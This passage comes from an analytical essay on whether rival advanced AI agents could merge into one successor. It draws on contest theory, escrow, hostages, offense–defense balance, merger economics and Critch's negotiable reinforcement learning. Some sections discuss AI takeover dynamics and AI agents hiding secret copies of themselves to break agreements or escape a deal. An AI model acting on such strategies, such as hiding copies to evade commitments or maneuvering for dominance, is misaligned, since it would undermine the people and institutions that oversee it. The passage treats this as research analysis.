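The successor could also protect the deal if it is already running and can defend what it receives. Once each agent has handed over more than a third of its resources, the successor owns more than either has left. In the example with eleven installments, this happens after the fourth. If strength depended only on the amount of resources, neither agent could then defeat the successor alone, and the most dangerous part of the transfer would be over. But one set of codes, or a hidden flaw in the successor, could still let an agent with fewer resources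 defeat it.

### Handing over everything at once

If both agents transferred everything at the same moment, neither would have to go first, but each would still have to verify that the other had given up control, including over its subagents. When the agents are far apart, signals between them take time, so neither can confirm the other's transfer before making its own.

Dai suggested a way to make it safe for an agent to transfer its resources first. The two agents could program their successor to pursue the compromise only after both had handed over control of their resources. If only one did, the successor would act exactly as that agent would have acted, so the agent that went first would lose nothing if the other backed out.

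This is a conditional commitment, and separate programs that can read each other's source code could make similar ones. For instance, a program could cooperate only with programs it can see will cooperate in return. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such programs open-source game theory and use the term "program equilibria" for the equilibria between their designers. Participants in the debate over Dai's proposal worked out that merging and exchanging source code can support the same agreements in a two-player game. Both can support any outcome that gives each player, on average, at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.

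That result is encouraging for mergers, but it assumes that the parties can verify the programs and tie them to real resources. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming this technology would exist. Reading a program shows what it would do, but doesn't prove that it controls the army. The successor machine in Dai's proposal would also need to know how A would fight B if the deal collapsed, so A would have to put those plans into a machine that B is helping to build and inspect.

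### Escrow and hostages

A neutral party could hold both agents' resources in escrow and release them to the successor only when everything has arrived. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, designed an automated version for ordinary purchases between strangers. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, holds the payment. In a dispute, each party can bet that it will convince an arbiter of its honesty. Schwartzbach proved that honest behavior is secure, in a strong sense, if and only if the arbiter is biased in favor of honest parties. An automated escrow may therefore still depend on an arbiter's judgment.

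A merger makes betrayal much more dangerous, because whoever held most of the two agents' resources could keep them. As Dai noted, when only two blocs are left, there is no neutral party to hold the resources instead. The agents might build one. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI will make it feasible to create institutions that faithfully pursue a given goal for a very long time. An escrow agent would only need to store resources and release them under fixed conditions, which should be easier to check than a successor with a complicated compromise goal. But it would have to be strong enough to resist both founders, and they would have to give it that strength without either of them seizing it.

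Sandholm and Wang also consider a third party that steps in only if an exchange fails. It would not have to hold everything the agents own, but it would still need a way to penalize a cheater.

The agents could also exchange hostages, meaning things that are valuable to their owner but useless to whoever holds them. Suppose each agent in the staged-transfer example gives the other a hostage worth 5 units to its owner, and an agent that cheats loses its hostage for good. Cheating then brings 100/k − 5 units, so seven steps are enough instead of eleven. Suitable hostages are hard to find. A copy of an AI would be a poor one, because the AI could easily make another. The only key to an irreplaceable archive would work better, but the holder might threaten to destroy it unless the owner accepted worse terms.

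### Hidden copies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Dai in 2019, argued that coordination might be much harder for AIs than for humans. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from a government or stay anonymous, and they are easier to punish if they break agreements. Software that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to break its promises much more easily. Ngo also expected AIs to have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans, which could make them less predictable to one another.

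*How to Count AIs*, an article about legal liability, notes that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one AI agent today is often a group of instances running on several models. This makes it hard to tell which AI caused some harm. It also makes it hard to be sure that every part of an AI has signed an agreement, or that every part has shut down.

Dai answered Ngo with his broader argument that designers will find minds that coordinate well. That is a reason to expect better methods eventually, but it does not explain how an agent could prove that no copy of it exists anywhere. Even if the agent let its partner inspect every data center it had disclosed, the partner would still have to worry about copies in undisclosed ones.

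The merger could survive a hidden copy of one of the original agents. The copy would need computers and electricity, so the successor could look for unexplained power use. It could also replace every old password. A copy with 1% of the world's resources would have little chance in an open fight, so it would probably wait for a crisis or use a weakness that only its original knew about. The successor would have to guard against this for as long as such copies might exist, and the yearly spending on security would reduce the savings that were supposed to justify the merger.

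## How much rival agents would gain by ending conflict

Two agents would accept the dangers of a handover only if they gained more than they lost by merging. Much of the gain would come from freeing the resources they had spent on attacking each other and defending themselves. Economists have a standard way to estimate such spending, based on a model Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

### What rivals spend on fighting

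In Tullock's model, N equal rivals compete for a prize worth R, such as territory or computers. Each agent i chooses how much to spend, Gᵢ, and wins with probability

pᵢ = Gᵢ^r / (G₁^r + G₂^r + … + G_N^r).

The exponent r measures how decisive the spending is. If r is 1, an agent that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. If r is 0.2, it wins only 53% of the time, because luck matters much more. No agent gets its spending back, even if it wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out that the same formula can describe agents that never fight but divide the prize according to their strength, so it also covers peacetime spending on arms.

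Suppose two rivals compete for 100 units and r is 1. If each spends 25, each can expect 50 − 25 = 25. An agent that cut its spending to 20 would win 44% of the time and expect only 24.4, and one that raised it to 30 would expect 24.5. Neither can gain by changing its spending alone, although both would be better off if both spent nothing.

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the solution for any number of rivals. Each spends r(N − 1)/N² times the prize, which adds up to

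total spending = r(N − 1)/N × R.

This result holds for r up to N/(N − 1), where the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. With a higher r, they would lose money on average by spending this much. Two rivals waste half the prize when r = 1 and a tenth of it when r = 0.2. Ten rivals with r = 0.2 waste 18%.

Nobody knows what value of r would apply to advanced AI agents. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates even for human conflicts, but they cite a study by Hess, who estimated that conflict cost 147 countries an average of 8% of their consumption between 1960 and 1992. The figure was 3.2% for the United States and 65% for Iraq.

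The waste can be larger when agents have to choose between arming and producing. In a model where everything they produce is open to seizure, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that two equal rivals spend a fraction r/(1 + r) of their resources on arms. This is still half when r is 1, but 17% instead of 10% when r is 0.2. Extending the model to ten rivals with the same r gives 64%, because each agent expects only a tenth of the common pool and so bears only a tenth of the output lost when it arms instead of producing. Real agents could probably keep much of their wealth out of one another's reach, which would make the waste much smaller.

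Conflict also puts more productive agents at a disadvantage. An agent that is good at producing gives up more when it makes weapons, so it makes fewer of them. With r = 1, an agent four times as productive as its rival wins only a third of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe Gonzalez's result that agents may turn down better technology even when it is free, because their rivals would respond by arming more. A merger would avoid these losses too.

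### The break-even line

A merged agent has losses of its own. Let ℓ be the share of its resources that it loses each year because its subagents are disloyal or badly informed, beyond what the separate agents were already losing. This share should also include a yearly portion of the cost of building and checking the merged agent. Let s be the share of the separate agents' wealth that rivals can attack. With a fixed prize, merging pays if

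s × r(N − 1)/N > ℓ.

The table shows how decisive fighting has to be before a merger is worth an extra loss of 10% or 1%. Williamson's model gives these losses for 90% and 99% compliance. The table assumes that one head can manage all the agents directly.

| Extra internal loss | Two rivals, all wealth open to attack | Two rivals, a fifth open to attack | Ten rivals, all wealth open to attack | Ten rivals, a fifth open to attack |
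|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | r > 0.20 | r > 1.00 | r > 0.11 | r > 0.56 |
| 1% | r > 0.02 | r > 0.10 | r > 0.011 | r > 0.056 |

If the subagents are very loyal, even mild conflict justifies a merger. If they are only fairly loyal and most wealth is safe from attack, two rivals should merge only if fighting is extremely decisive.

Most of the saving comes from the last merger, when two rivals become one. With r = 0.2 and all wealth open to attack, going from ten rivals to two reduces the waste only from 18% to 10%, and the last merger saves the remaining 10%. So the agents would gain the most from the merger that Dai thought might fail for lack of a neutral party.

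A merger saves nothing if the merged agents keep competing just as hard inside it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model groups that first fight one another for a prize, after which the members of the winning group fight over their shares. Four agents with r = 1 waste 75% of the prize whether each fights alone or all four unite and then compete for shares. Two pairs waste 62.5%, because agents put less effort into winning a prize they will have to fight over again. But if group members can commit to a way of sharing the prize, uniting everyone wastes the least. Dai's compromise utility function is such a commitment, provided the subagents adopt it.

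### When a world of rivals can last

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when independent contenders can coexist. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without any authority above them. His examples are rival states, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and gold miners defending their claims. Such a system can be orderly and stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (r is low enough) and each contender earns enough to survive.

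The decisiveness of fighting can determine whether a small lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two agents spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting in every round, then divide everything in proportion to their spending raised to the power r, where a higher r means more decisive fighting. One agent starts with 10% more than the other. If r is 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 5% after one round and 2% after two. If r is 1.5, its lead grows to 15% after one round and 24% after two, and after ten rounds it has more than 200 times as much as its rival.

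The minimum income limits how many contenders can survive. If they compete for 100 units a year with r = 0.2 and each needs 5 units to keep running, at most 16 can survive. The world would still be plural, but it could be fragile if it were crowded. In Hanson's em economy, where wages barely cover running costs, a small increase in military spending could put many independent ems out of business.

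If either condition fails, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way to hierarchy or to what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources for long. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves too much to be worth defending. Amorphy seems unlikely for agents that depend on data centers and power plants, so hierarchy is the more relevant danger.

Under Hirshleifer's conditions, a merger is most attractive at intermediate values of r, where rivals waste a lot by fighting but none is about to win. When r is low, rivals can coexist, but they waste little and so have less to gain from merging. When r is high, they waste a lot, but one of them may defeat the others before they can agree on terms.

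### Offense and defense

In practice, a unit of resources often achieves more in attack than in defense, or the reverse, but the contest model treats the two as equally effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure this offense–defense balance by comparing the resources a defender uses with the least an attacker would need to achieve a given degree of success. An old military rule of thumb is that attackers need three times the defender's strength at the point where they try to break through.

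In a variation on the contest model, two agents each own half of everything and try to take the other's half, with r = 1. They waste half of everything if attack and defense are equally effective, 37.5% if a unit of defense is worth three units of attack, 18% if it is worth nine, and 2% if it is worth 99. With a strong enough defense, agents can largely ignore one another, which is why Assadi counts strong defense among three ways to escape competitive pressure.

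Spending also falls when attack has the advantage. If a unit of attack is worth nine units of defense, the agents again waste 18%, but each loses its property nine times out of ten. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a model where two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive forces to deter attacks and the wars that happen are large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and cheaper.

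Strong defense therefore favors plurality, because separate agents need few resources to protect themselves. Agents would save the most by merging when offense has a moderate advantage. A very large advantage makes the handover more dangerous and gives the stronger side a reason to attack instead of negotiating.

### How AI could shift the balance

AI will probably let both sides deploy far more drones and search far more software for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that such increases often help attackers at first and defenders later. In their simplest case, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, while a complete wall may be very hard to get past.

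They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system contains 100 unknown flaws and each side finds some at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again has 9, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Defenders do even better if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws.

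When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, people still regularly found flaws that automated tools missed. AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws, which should bring the phase that favors defenders closer. But Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them. If a system has 100 flaws and both sides find them all, but the defender has repaired only half, the attacker can use the other 50. New software also brings new flaws. An advanced agent that could rewrite and test its own systems quickly might get through the phase that favors attackers, while one that depended on old software or slow human approval could remain vulnerable.

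Not all physical weapons follow this pattern. Suppose each of a ship's defensive missiles has a 90% chance of stopping the incoming missile it targets. If 10 missiles arrive and the ship fires one at each, one gets through on average. If 1,000 arrive and the ship again fires one at each, the average rises to 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could ever fire enough missiles to stop every attack, since the defensive missiles would start to interfere with one another. Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers each.

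Interstellar distances give defenders several advantages. An attacker four light-years away sees its target as it was four years ago and has to bring its forces along, while the defender can use the energy of a whole star. The attacker could send hostile software at the speed of light, but the defender could refuse to run anything it receives.

Destroying a distant target may be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram projectile moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 million tons of TNT. A target four light-years away could see the launch four years before impact, but only about two weeks before if the projectile moved at 99% of the speed of light. The defender could still survive by spreading its assets among many moving structures, whose positions the attacker would have to guess. An agent that wants its rival's resources also gains little by destroying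 them. Distant agents would therefore have more to fear from a rival that feels threatened by them than from one that wants their resources.

### Saving most of the cost without merging

Separate agents could also agree to spend less on weapons. Suppose two rivals compete for a new prize of 100 every year, with r = 1, and sign a treaty to spend 5 each instead of 25. Each then earns 45 a year instead of 25, and the treaty saves 80% as much as a merger would. A cheater would do best by spending about 17, earning about 60 that year. But if the other side responded by going back to 25 for good, the cheater would earn 20 less in every later year than under the treaty. Cheating is therefore unattractive to an agent that values next year's income at more than about 43% of this year's. The very patient agents in Dai's argument would easily meet this condition, but they would still have to detect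 cheating, which is harder with hidden software weapons than with missiles.

Deterrence can save rivals a lot of resources even without an arms treaty. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two equal rivals that arm first and then decide whether to fight. They could avoid war by dividing their output according to each side's odds of winning, but each would then arm as heavily as for war. Alternatively, each could receive what it would expect to get from a war, plus half of the output that war would have destroyed. The more destructive a war would be, the less there would be to win by force, so weapons are less useful in bargaining under this rule. The table shows the share of their resources the rivals keep in the version of the model where all output is open to seizure. A merged agent without internal losses would keep 100%.

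| Situation | War | Division by odds of winning | Equal split of avoided damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, war destroys half | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| r = 1, war destroys 90% | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| r = 0.2, war destroys half | 42% | 83% | 91% |
| r = 0.2, war destroys 90% | 8% | 83% | 98% |

When war would be ruinous and the agents share the avoided damage equally, a merger can save them only another 2–9%. They could easily lose that much to disloyal or badly informed subagents. But this holds only while both sides can do serious damage. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that defensive technologies such as missile shields can be very destabilizing, because a side protected from retaliation is less afraid to attack. The essay also argues that no technology inherently favors offense or defense, and that peace depends more on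 statecraft than on inventions.

More seriously, winning a war may remove a rival forever. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second period to their model, in which the winner of an earlier war keeps everything that survived and no longer needs weapons. Two equal rivals who care as much about the future as the present prefer war to an armed peace if the war would destroy less than 20% of resources with r = 1, or less than about 5% with r = 0.2. The more they value the future, the more damage they will accept, so patience can encourage conquest when defeat is permanent, even though it can support a treaty when a defeated rival can recover. If the agents could merge safely, they would also no longer need weapons, and they would avoid the damage and risk of war.

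Property rights are another alternative, because they reduce the share of wealth that rivals can attack. Partial protection may not help, though. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite work by Gonzalez in which people are sometimes worse off with moderately secure property than with very insecure property. But suppose courts and joint monitors fully protected 80% of what two agents owned. With r = 0.2, the agents would then waste only 2% of their wealth on conflict over the rest. If the courts and monitors cost another 3%, a merger would leave the agents better off only if its extra internal losses and yearly share of the setup cost totaled less than 5%.

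## Why agents may prefer that others merge

When there are only two agents, neither can stay out while others merge. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, point out that two parties who know all the relevant facts and can make binding agreements will cooperate fully if it benefits both. With three or more agents, one may do best by staying out while the rest merge. If every agent hopes to be that one, a merger of all of them can fail even though it would leave them all better off.

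### The merger paradox

*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that competitors can lose money by merging. Suppose three identical firms sell the same product, have no production costs and choose their output simultaneously. The price is 1 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/4, the price is 1/4 and each firm earns 1/16.

If two of the firms merge, the new firm has a reason to produce less, because extra output lowers the price of everything that both halves sell. It cuts production from 1/2 to 1/3, and the third firm responds by expanding from 1/4 to 1/3. Each of the two firms now earns 1/9. The merged pair used to earn 2/16 between them, so they have lost 11%, while the outsider earns 78% more. If all three merge, they earn 1/4, which is a third more than the 3/16 they earned separately.

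With n firms in this market, each earns 1/(n + 1)². If m of them merge, the merger raises their joint profit only when

(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)².

A merger passes this test only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. With five firms, a merger of four just breaks even. With ten firms, at least nine would have to merge to gain anything, and with 100 firms, at least 92 would.

The 80% threshold assumes that merging does not make the firms more efficient, that no new firms enter and that the price falls in a straight line as output rises. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a different demand curve under which every merger is profitable. Mergers are also profitable if firms set prices instead of quantities, but firms outside the merger then gain more than the merging firms, so each firm still has reason to wait for others to merge.

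Arms races can follow the same pattern. In Tullock's contest model with r = 1, ten equal rivals competing for 100 units keep 1 unit each after spending on weapons. If two of them merge, each of the nine remaining rivals keeps 1.23 units, so the merged pair has less than the 2 units its members had between them, while the other eight each gain. If all ten merged, they could keep 10 units each, but if only nine merged, the holdout would keep 25.

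In both models, a merged agent is no stronger than an outsider. This is hard to believe if the merged agent controls nine-tenths of the world's computers. Holding out is therefore most attractive when an agent can protect itself from a much larger one.

### Will the others merge anyway?

A holdout gains only if the others merge without it. In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) model agents that consider how the others will respond before refusing to merge. In the market with three firms, each would earn 1/12 if all three merged. If one firm left and the other two stayed merged, it would earn 1/9 and they would earn 1/18 each. But those two could earn 1/16 each by separating, so they would separate, and the firm that left would also earn 1/16. Since this is less than 1/12, the firm does better to join.

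The result changes if the other two have reason to stay together. Suppose three agents can produce a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. If all three cooperate, each gets 1. If one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, the one that left gets 2 and the others get 0.25 each. If those two also separate, all three get nothing. Since 0.25 is better than nothing, the other two will keep cooperating, so the first agent gains by leaving.

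Ray and Vohra also worked out what happens with more firms in the original market, if agreements are permanent. With up to four firms, all of them merge. With five to ten, one stays outside, and with 11 to 18, two do. With 100 firms, their formula implies that 92 merge and eight stay outside, and each outsider earns as much as the 92 put together.

Dai's kind of merger could make holding out safer, because the original agents shut down and cannot easily separate again. A merged agent could still discourage holdouts by binding itself to behave as if it had not merged. In the three-firm market, a merged pair that committed to the two firms' old combined output of 1/2 would leave both its own profit and the outsider's unchanged.

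In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, Maskin (2016) gives an example in which even the agent organizing the merger would rather stay out. Agents 1 and 2 can produce 12 together, 1 and 3 can produce 13, 2 and 3 can produce 14, and all three can produce 24. An agent produces nothing alone, but receives 9 if the other two cooperate.

Suppose agent 1 tries to recruit agent 2. If agent 2 refuses, they will compete to recruit agent 3. Agent 1 would offer agent 3 up to 4, because the two would produce 13 together but agent 1 would receive 9 if it lost. Agent 2 would offer up to 5, so it would win by offering 4 and keep 10. Agent 1 must therefore offer agent 2 at least 10. It must also offer agent 3 at least 9, which agent 3 would get by staying out. That leaves agent 1 with at most 5 of the 24 units, so it does better to recruit nobody and collect 9 while agents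 2 and 3 cooperate.

The three agents then have 23 units together, and they could still gain the missing unit by renegotiating. According to Ray and Vohra's survey, renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome under certain conditions, one of which is that all the agents together can do at least as well as they could in any arrangement of smaller groups. A merged agent would meet this condition if, as Dai argued, it could leave its divisions alone whenever central control did not help. But renegotiation takes time, and an agent that already receives 9 units for doing nothing can wait for a good offer.

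### Allies who must divide the prize

Agents that don't want to merge could form an alliance against a common rival. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) ask whether two of three rivals would gain by defeating the third together and then fighting each other over the prize. They point to the United States and the Soviet Union, which were allies against Nazi Germany and opponents soon after.

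In the model, each rival chooses how much effort to put into fighting for a prize worth 1. If the three are equally strong, the two allies have two-thirds of the total strength but win only 46% of the time. This is because each ally would like the other to put in more of the effort, and each expects just 0.375 from beating the third rival, since another fight will follow. The table shows what each rival can expect after subtracting its effort. The last three rows extend the model to closer forms of cooperation.

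| Arrangement | Each of the pair | Third rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Two ally, then fight over the prize | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| Two ally and share the prize equally, but choose their own effort | 0.219 | 0.375 |
| Two merge and choose their effort jointly | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| All three merge and share the prize equally | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Esteban and Sákovics found that among three rivals, no two would both want a temporary alliance, however strength is distributed. But alliances can form under the different assumption that members divide the prize without fighting over it, at least when the third rival is much weaker than the two together. A model by Niou and Tan, in which allies can sign nonaggression pacts and share the loser's resources, leads to almost the opposite conclusion.

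Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) studied three-player contests in the laboratory. Weakly motivated players had reason to join an alliance and rely on a partner's effort, so strongly motivated players preferred to compete alone. Choosing to form an alliance also seemed to make players try harder, which the researchers connect with in-group favoritism.

This is more of a problem for alliances than for mergers. A merged pair has one goal, so its parts have no reason to save their strength for a later fight. In the table, merging makes the pair slightly better off than fighting separately. The outsider gains more than the pair does, but it would gain even more by joining a merger of all three.

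### Would weaker AIs unite against a leader?

In January 2026, Millidge argued that alliances would probably prevent any one AI from taking over. He acknowledges that an AI with a small lead can invest more than its rivals, so it might grow faster and eventually overwhelm them. Strategy games such as *Civilization* often work this way when one person plays against the computer, but when several people play, they see the danger and unite against whoever is ahead. In Millidge's experience, they usually end up in two evenly matched blocs that stay at war.

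Millidge expects AIs to behave similarly. Suppose a leader has 40% of all resources and three rivals have 20% each. The leader can defeat any one of them, but not all three together. He thinks the result would be a fairly stable oligopoly, unless the leader grew extremely fast or gained a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

The leader could also look for partners. If it merged with one rival, it would control 60%, and it could offer that rival more than the one-third weight its resources justify. Each weaker agent might accept the offer for fear that another would accept first. The weaker agents also face the problem that Esteban and Sákovics describe, because each would like to leave the work of containing the leader to the others. They could solve this problem by merging with one another, but that would leave only two agents.

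Millidge acknowledges that balancing is stronger in games than in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, while historical empires communicated slowly and had other aims. Advanced AIs would probably communicate at least as well as players do, but an AI that wants paperclips has reason to care about its rank only as a means to more paperclips.

He also concedes that AIs might escape the stalemate even though players can't, because a game has only one winner, while the universe can be shared. The blocs could divide its resources according to their relative power, either by treaty or by merging. Balancing can therefore explain how a large group of agents survives an ambitious leader, but it doesn't give two equal blocs a reason to refuse a merger. When only two blocs are left, neither can free-ride on a merger between others, and the main obstacle to merging is the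 danger of the handover.

### Bringing in the holdouts

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can stop free-riding. In the three-firm market, a firm that refused would then prevent the merger and earn 1/16, so a share of 1/12 is enough to persuade it to sign. The public-good example is harder because the other two would want to drop the condition after a refusal. They would get 0.25 each by going ahead and nothing otherwise. AI agents might be able to bind themselves to the condition with a conditional successor like the one Dai suggested, if they could verify it.

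Such a contract also gives every agent a veto. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of refusing, all of them will sign only 37% of the time. Easy copying makes this worse, because an agent could sign the contract and secretly set up another AI to stay outside.

The agents could instead pay holdouts to join, but this may cost too much. Suppose one of the three firms tries to buy the other two and would merge with any firm it bought. Each seller could earn 1/9 as the only holdout, so neither will accept less. The buyer would pay 2/9 for a monopoly worth 1/4 and keep 1/36, less than the 1/16 it earned before. With four firms, the three sellers would together demand more than the monopoly is worth. *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) similarly finds that a firm can buy all its competitors only in industries with relatively few firms.

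Payments can also encourage blackmail. In a model by Gomes and Jehiel, described in Ray and Vohra's survey, three agents earn 6 each on their own, while any two can form a partnership that gives them 5 each and the third nothing. Nobody would want such a partnership without payments, but when payments are possible, pairs keep forming partnerships so that the third agent will pay them to separate. The third agent can prevent repeated blackmail only if its payment also buys a lasting promise not to do it again.

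The merging firms could also threaten to flood the market until a holdout earned nothing, but Ray and Vohra consider it absurd to expect firms to do this, because they would ruin themselves too. An AI could make such a threat more believable by showing that its successor is built to carry it out. But a holdout could also rewrite itself never to give in, and if both made these commitments, the successor would carry out the threat.

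### When staying outside is dangerous

Whether an agent joins a merger depends largely on how the merger would affect it as an outsider. Outsiders can benefit if the merged agents make fewer weapons or if their discoveries spread. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that a research coalition of all firms would be best for society when discoveries spread easily, but that it rarely forms because firms free-ride. AI agents that can quickly copy one another's methods would also be tempted to let others merge and use their discoveries.

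Outsiders lose if the merged agent becomes strong enough to take what they own, and this risk gives every agent a reason to join early. Strong defense also helps plurality by making it safer to stay separate. If attackers have a large advantage, a single merger could start a rush to join.

The best design for a merger may depend on whether outsiders gain or lose from it. *Stable Organizations with Externalities* models an organization as a network of links between its members. If outsiders gain when others cooperate, the organizations that emerge have only just enough links to hold together. A member who leaves can then split the group and lose the benefits of its cooperation. If outsiders lose, every member is linked to every other, so the rest stay together and a member who leaves bears the harm of being outside. A merger that nobody can undo is therefore better at deterring holdouts when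 outsiders lose.

Even when agents fear being left out, they may not all merge. *Bargaining, coalitions and externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) gives a four-party example in which outsiders never gain from others' cooperation, yet the outcome is still inefficient.

Agents may also exclude others on purpose. Suppose any two of three agents can secure 1 unit for themselves and leave the third with nothing, while all three together could produce 1.2. Two agents would get 0.5 each by splitting their unit equally but only 0.4 each in an equal merger of three, so they leave the third out. Once a binding agreement protects their 0.5 each, they can admit the third agent and take part of the extra 0.2. The last agent to join then gets the worst terms, whereas in Maskin's example the last agent could demand at least the 9 units it already receives.

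## Whether a compromise between goals would last

An agent that gives up its resources needs to know that the merged agent will still follow the agreed terms long afterward. In Dai's proposal, those terms are a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions, with fixed weights. Fixed weights suit agents that have the same beliefs and are equally patient. If the agents differ in beliefs or patience, they can usually get a better deal by letting the weights change over time, but one of them may later regret agreeing.

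### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for weighted sums is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, restated in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. According to the theorem, if the parties share the same beliefs, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Founders who want a Pareto-optimal plan therefore only have to agree on the weights. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Even a plan that serves one founder and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, with weights of 1 and 0.

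As in the example of paperclips and thumbtacks, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum may ignore one of the goals, even if the founders agree about all the facts. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, and another with the same kind of goal for staples. If a merged agent that weighted the two goals equally had an 80% chance of success with paperclips and 79% with staples, it would pursue only paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

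A lottery can also solve this problem, and Critch's version of the theorem allows for one. The merged agent chooses between plans at random at the start and then sticks to its choice. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI would have a 40% chance of success and the staple AI 39.5%. This fits the theorem because the founders can set the weights so that both goals score exactly the same and the agent is indifferent between them. But if the agent recalculated the weighted sum after one goal became slightly easier, it would switch to that goal regardless of the coin flip.

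### Founders who disagree about the facts

Dai also describes two AIs that find a safe with a combination lock. Each values the contents at 3 units, and each attempt costs a dollar that could otherwise buy something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from an attempt, so both try. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

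Each AI judges the merger by its own beliefs, although an outsider might think the merged agent sensible, since at most one of the AIs is right. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory.

Critch worked out how such an agent would behave. It would not average the founders' beliefs, but would use each founder's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that founder. If each attempt on the safe is for the benefit of the AI that proposed it, the merged agent values both at 2.7 and makes both. It also gives more weight to whichever founder better predicted what it has observed. If founder i began with weight wᵢ, its new weight is proportional to

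wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations),

where Pᵢ is the probability that founder i's beliefs gave to those observations, given the agent's actions.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, while Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

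A robot that follows Critch's rule can offer the owners this deal, unlike one with fixed weights. Suppose the owners start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice's new weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

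The arrangement works like a bet. Critch also shows that this robot is less irrational than it looks, because it acts like an expected-utility maximizer that believes a hidden coin toss settled both how the world works and whose goal is right. As it sees more of the world, it becomes more confident about how the coin landed.

Even a small disagreement can shift nearly all the weight if it lasts. Suppose one founder correctly believes that a certain kind of event happens on 55% of occasions, the other believes 45%, and neither learns from experience. If they start with equal weights, the better predictor will typically have a weight of about 0.9 after 110 occasions. If both founders can learn from experience, their predictions will usually converge, and the weights will then stop shifting.

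Critch assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they could share it before merging, or one could trade its evidence to the other for more weight. Advanced AIs with access to the same data might then have few disagreements left. The disagreements most likely to remain are about things nobody can test beforehand, such as how a new technology will turn out, and these could matter a great deal.

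### Would the loser accept the result?

When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, whereas an even split would have given him 20, so he now wants to renegotiate. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, but only if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

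Desai, Critch and Russell simulated a compromise between two goals in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). An agent moved around a small grid for two parties, each of whom wanted it to reach a different square. One party believed every move would work as intended. The other believed the ground was slippery and each move would fail 20% of the time. When the ground was not slippery, the agent first headed for the second party's square, then turned toward the first party's after eight successful moves in a row. The second party's beliefs gave those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the odds had shifted by a factor of about six in favor of the first party's beliefs.

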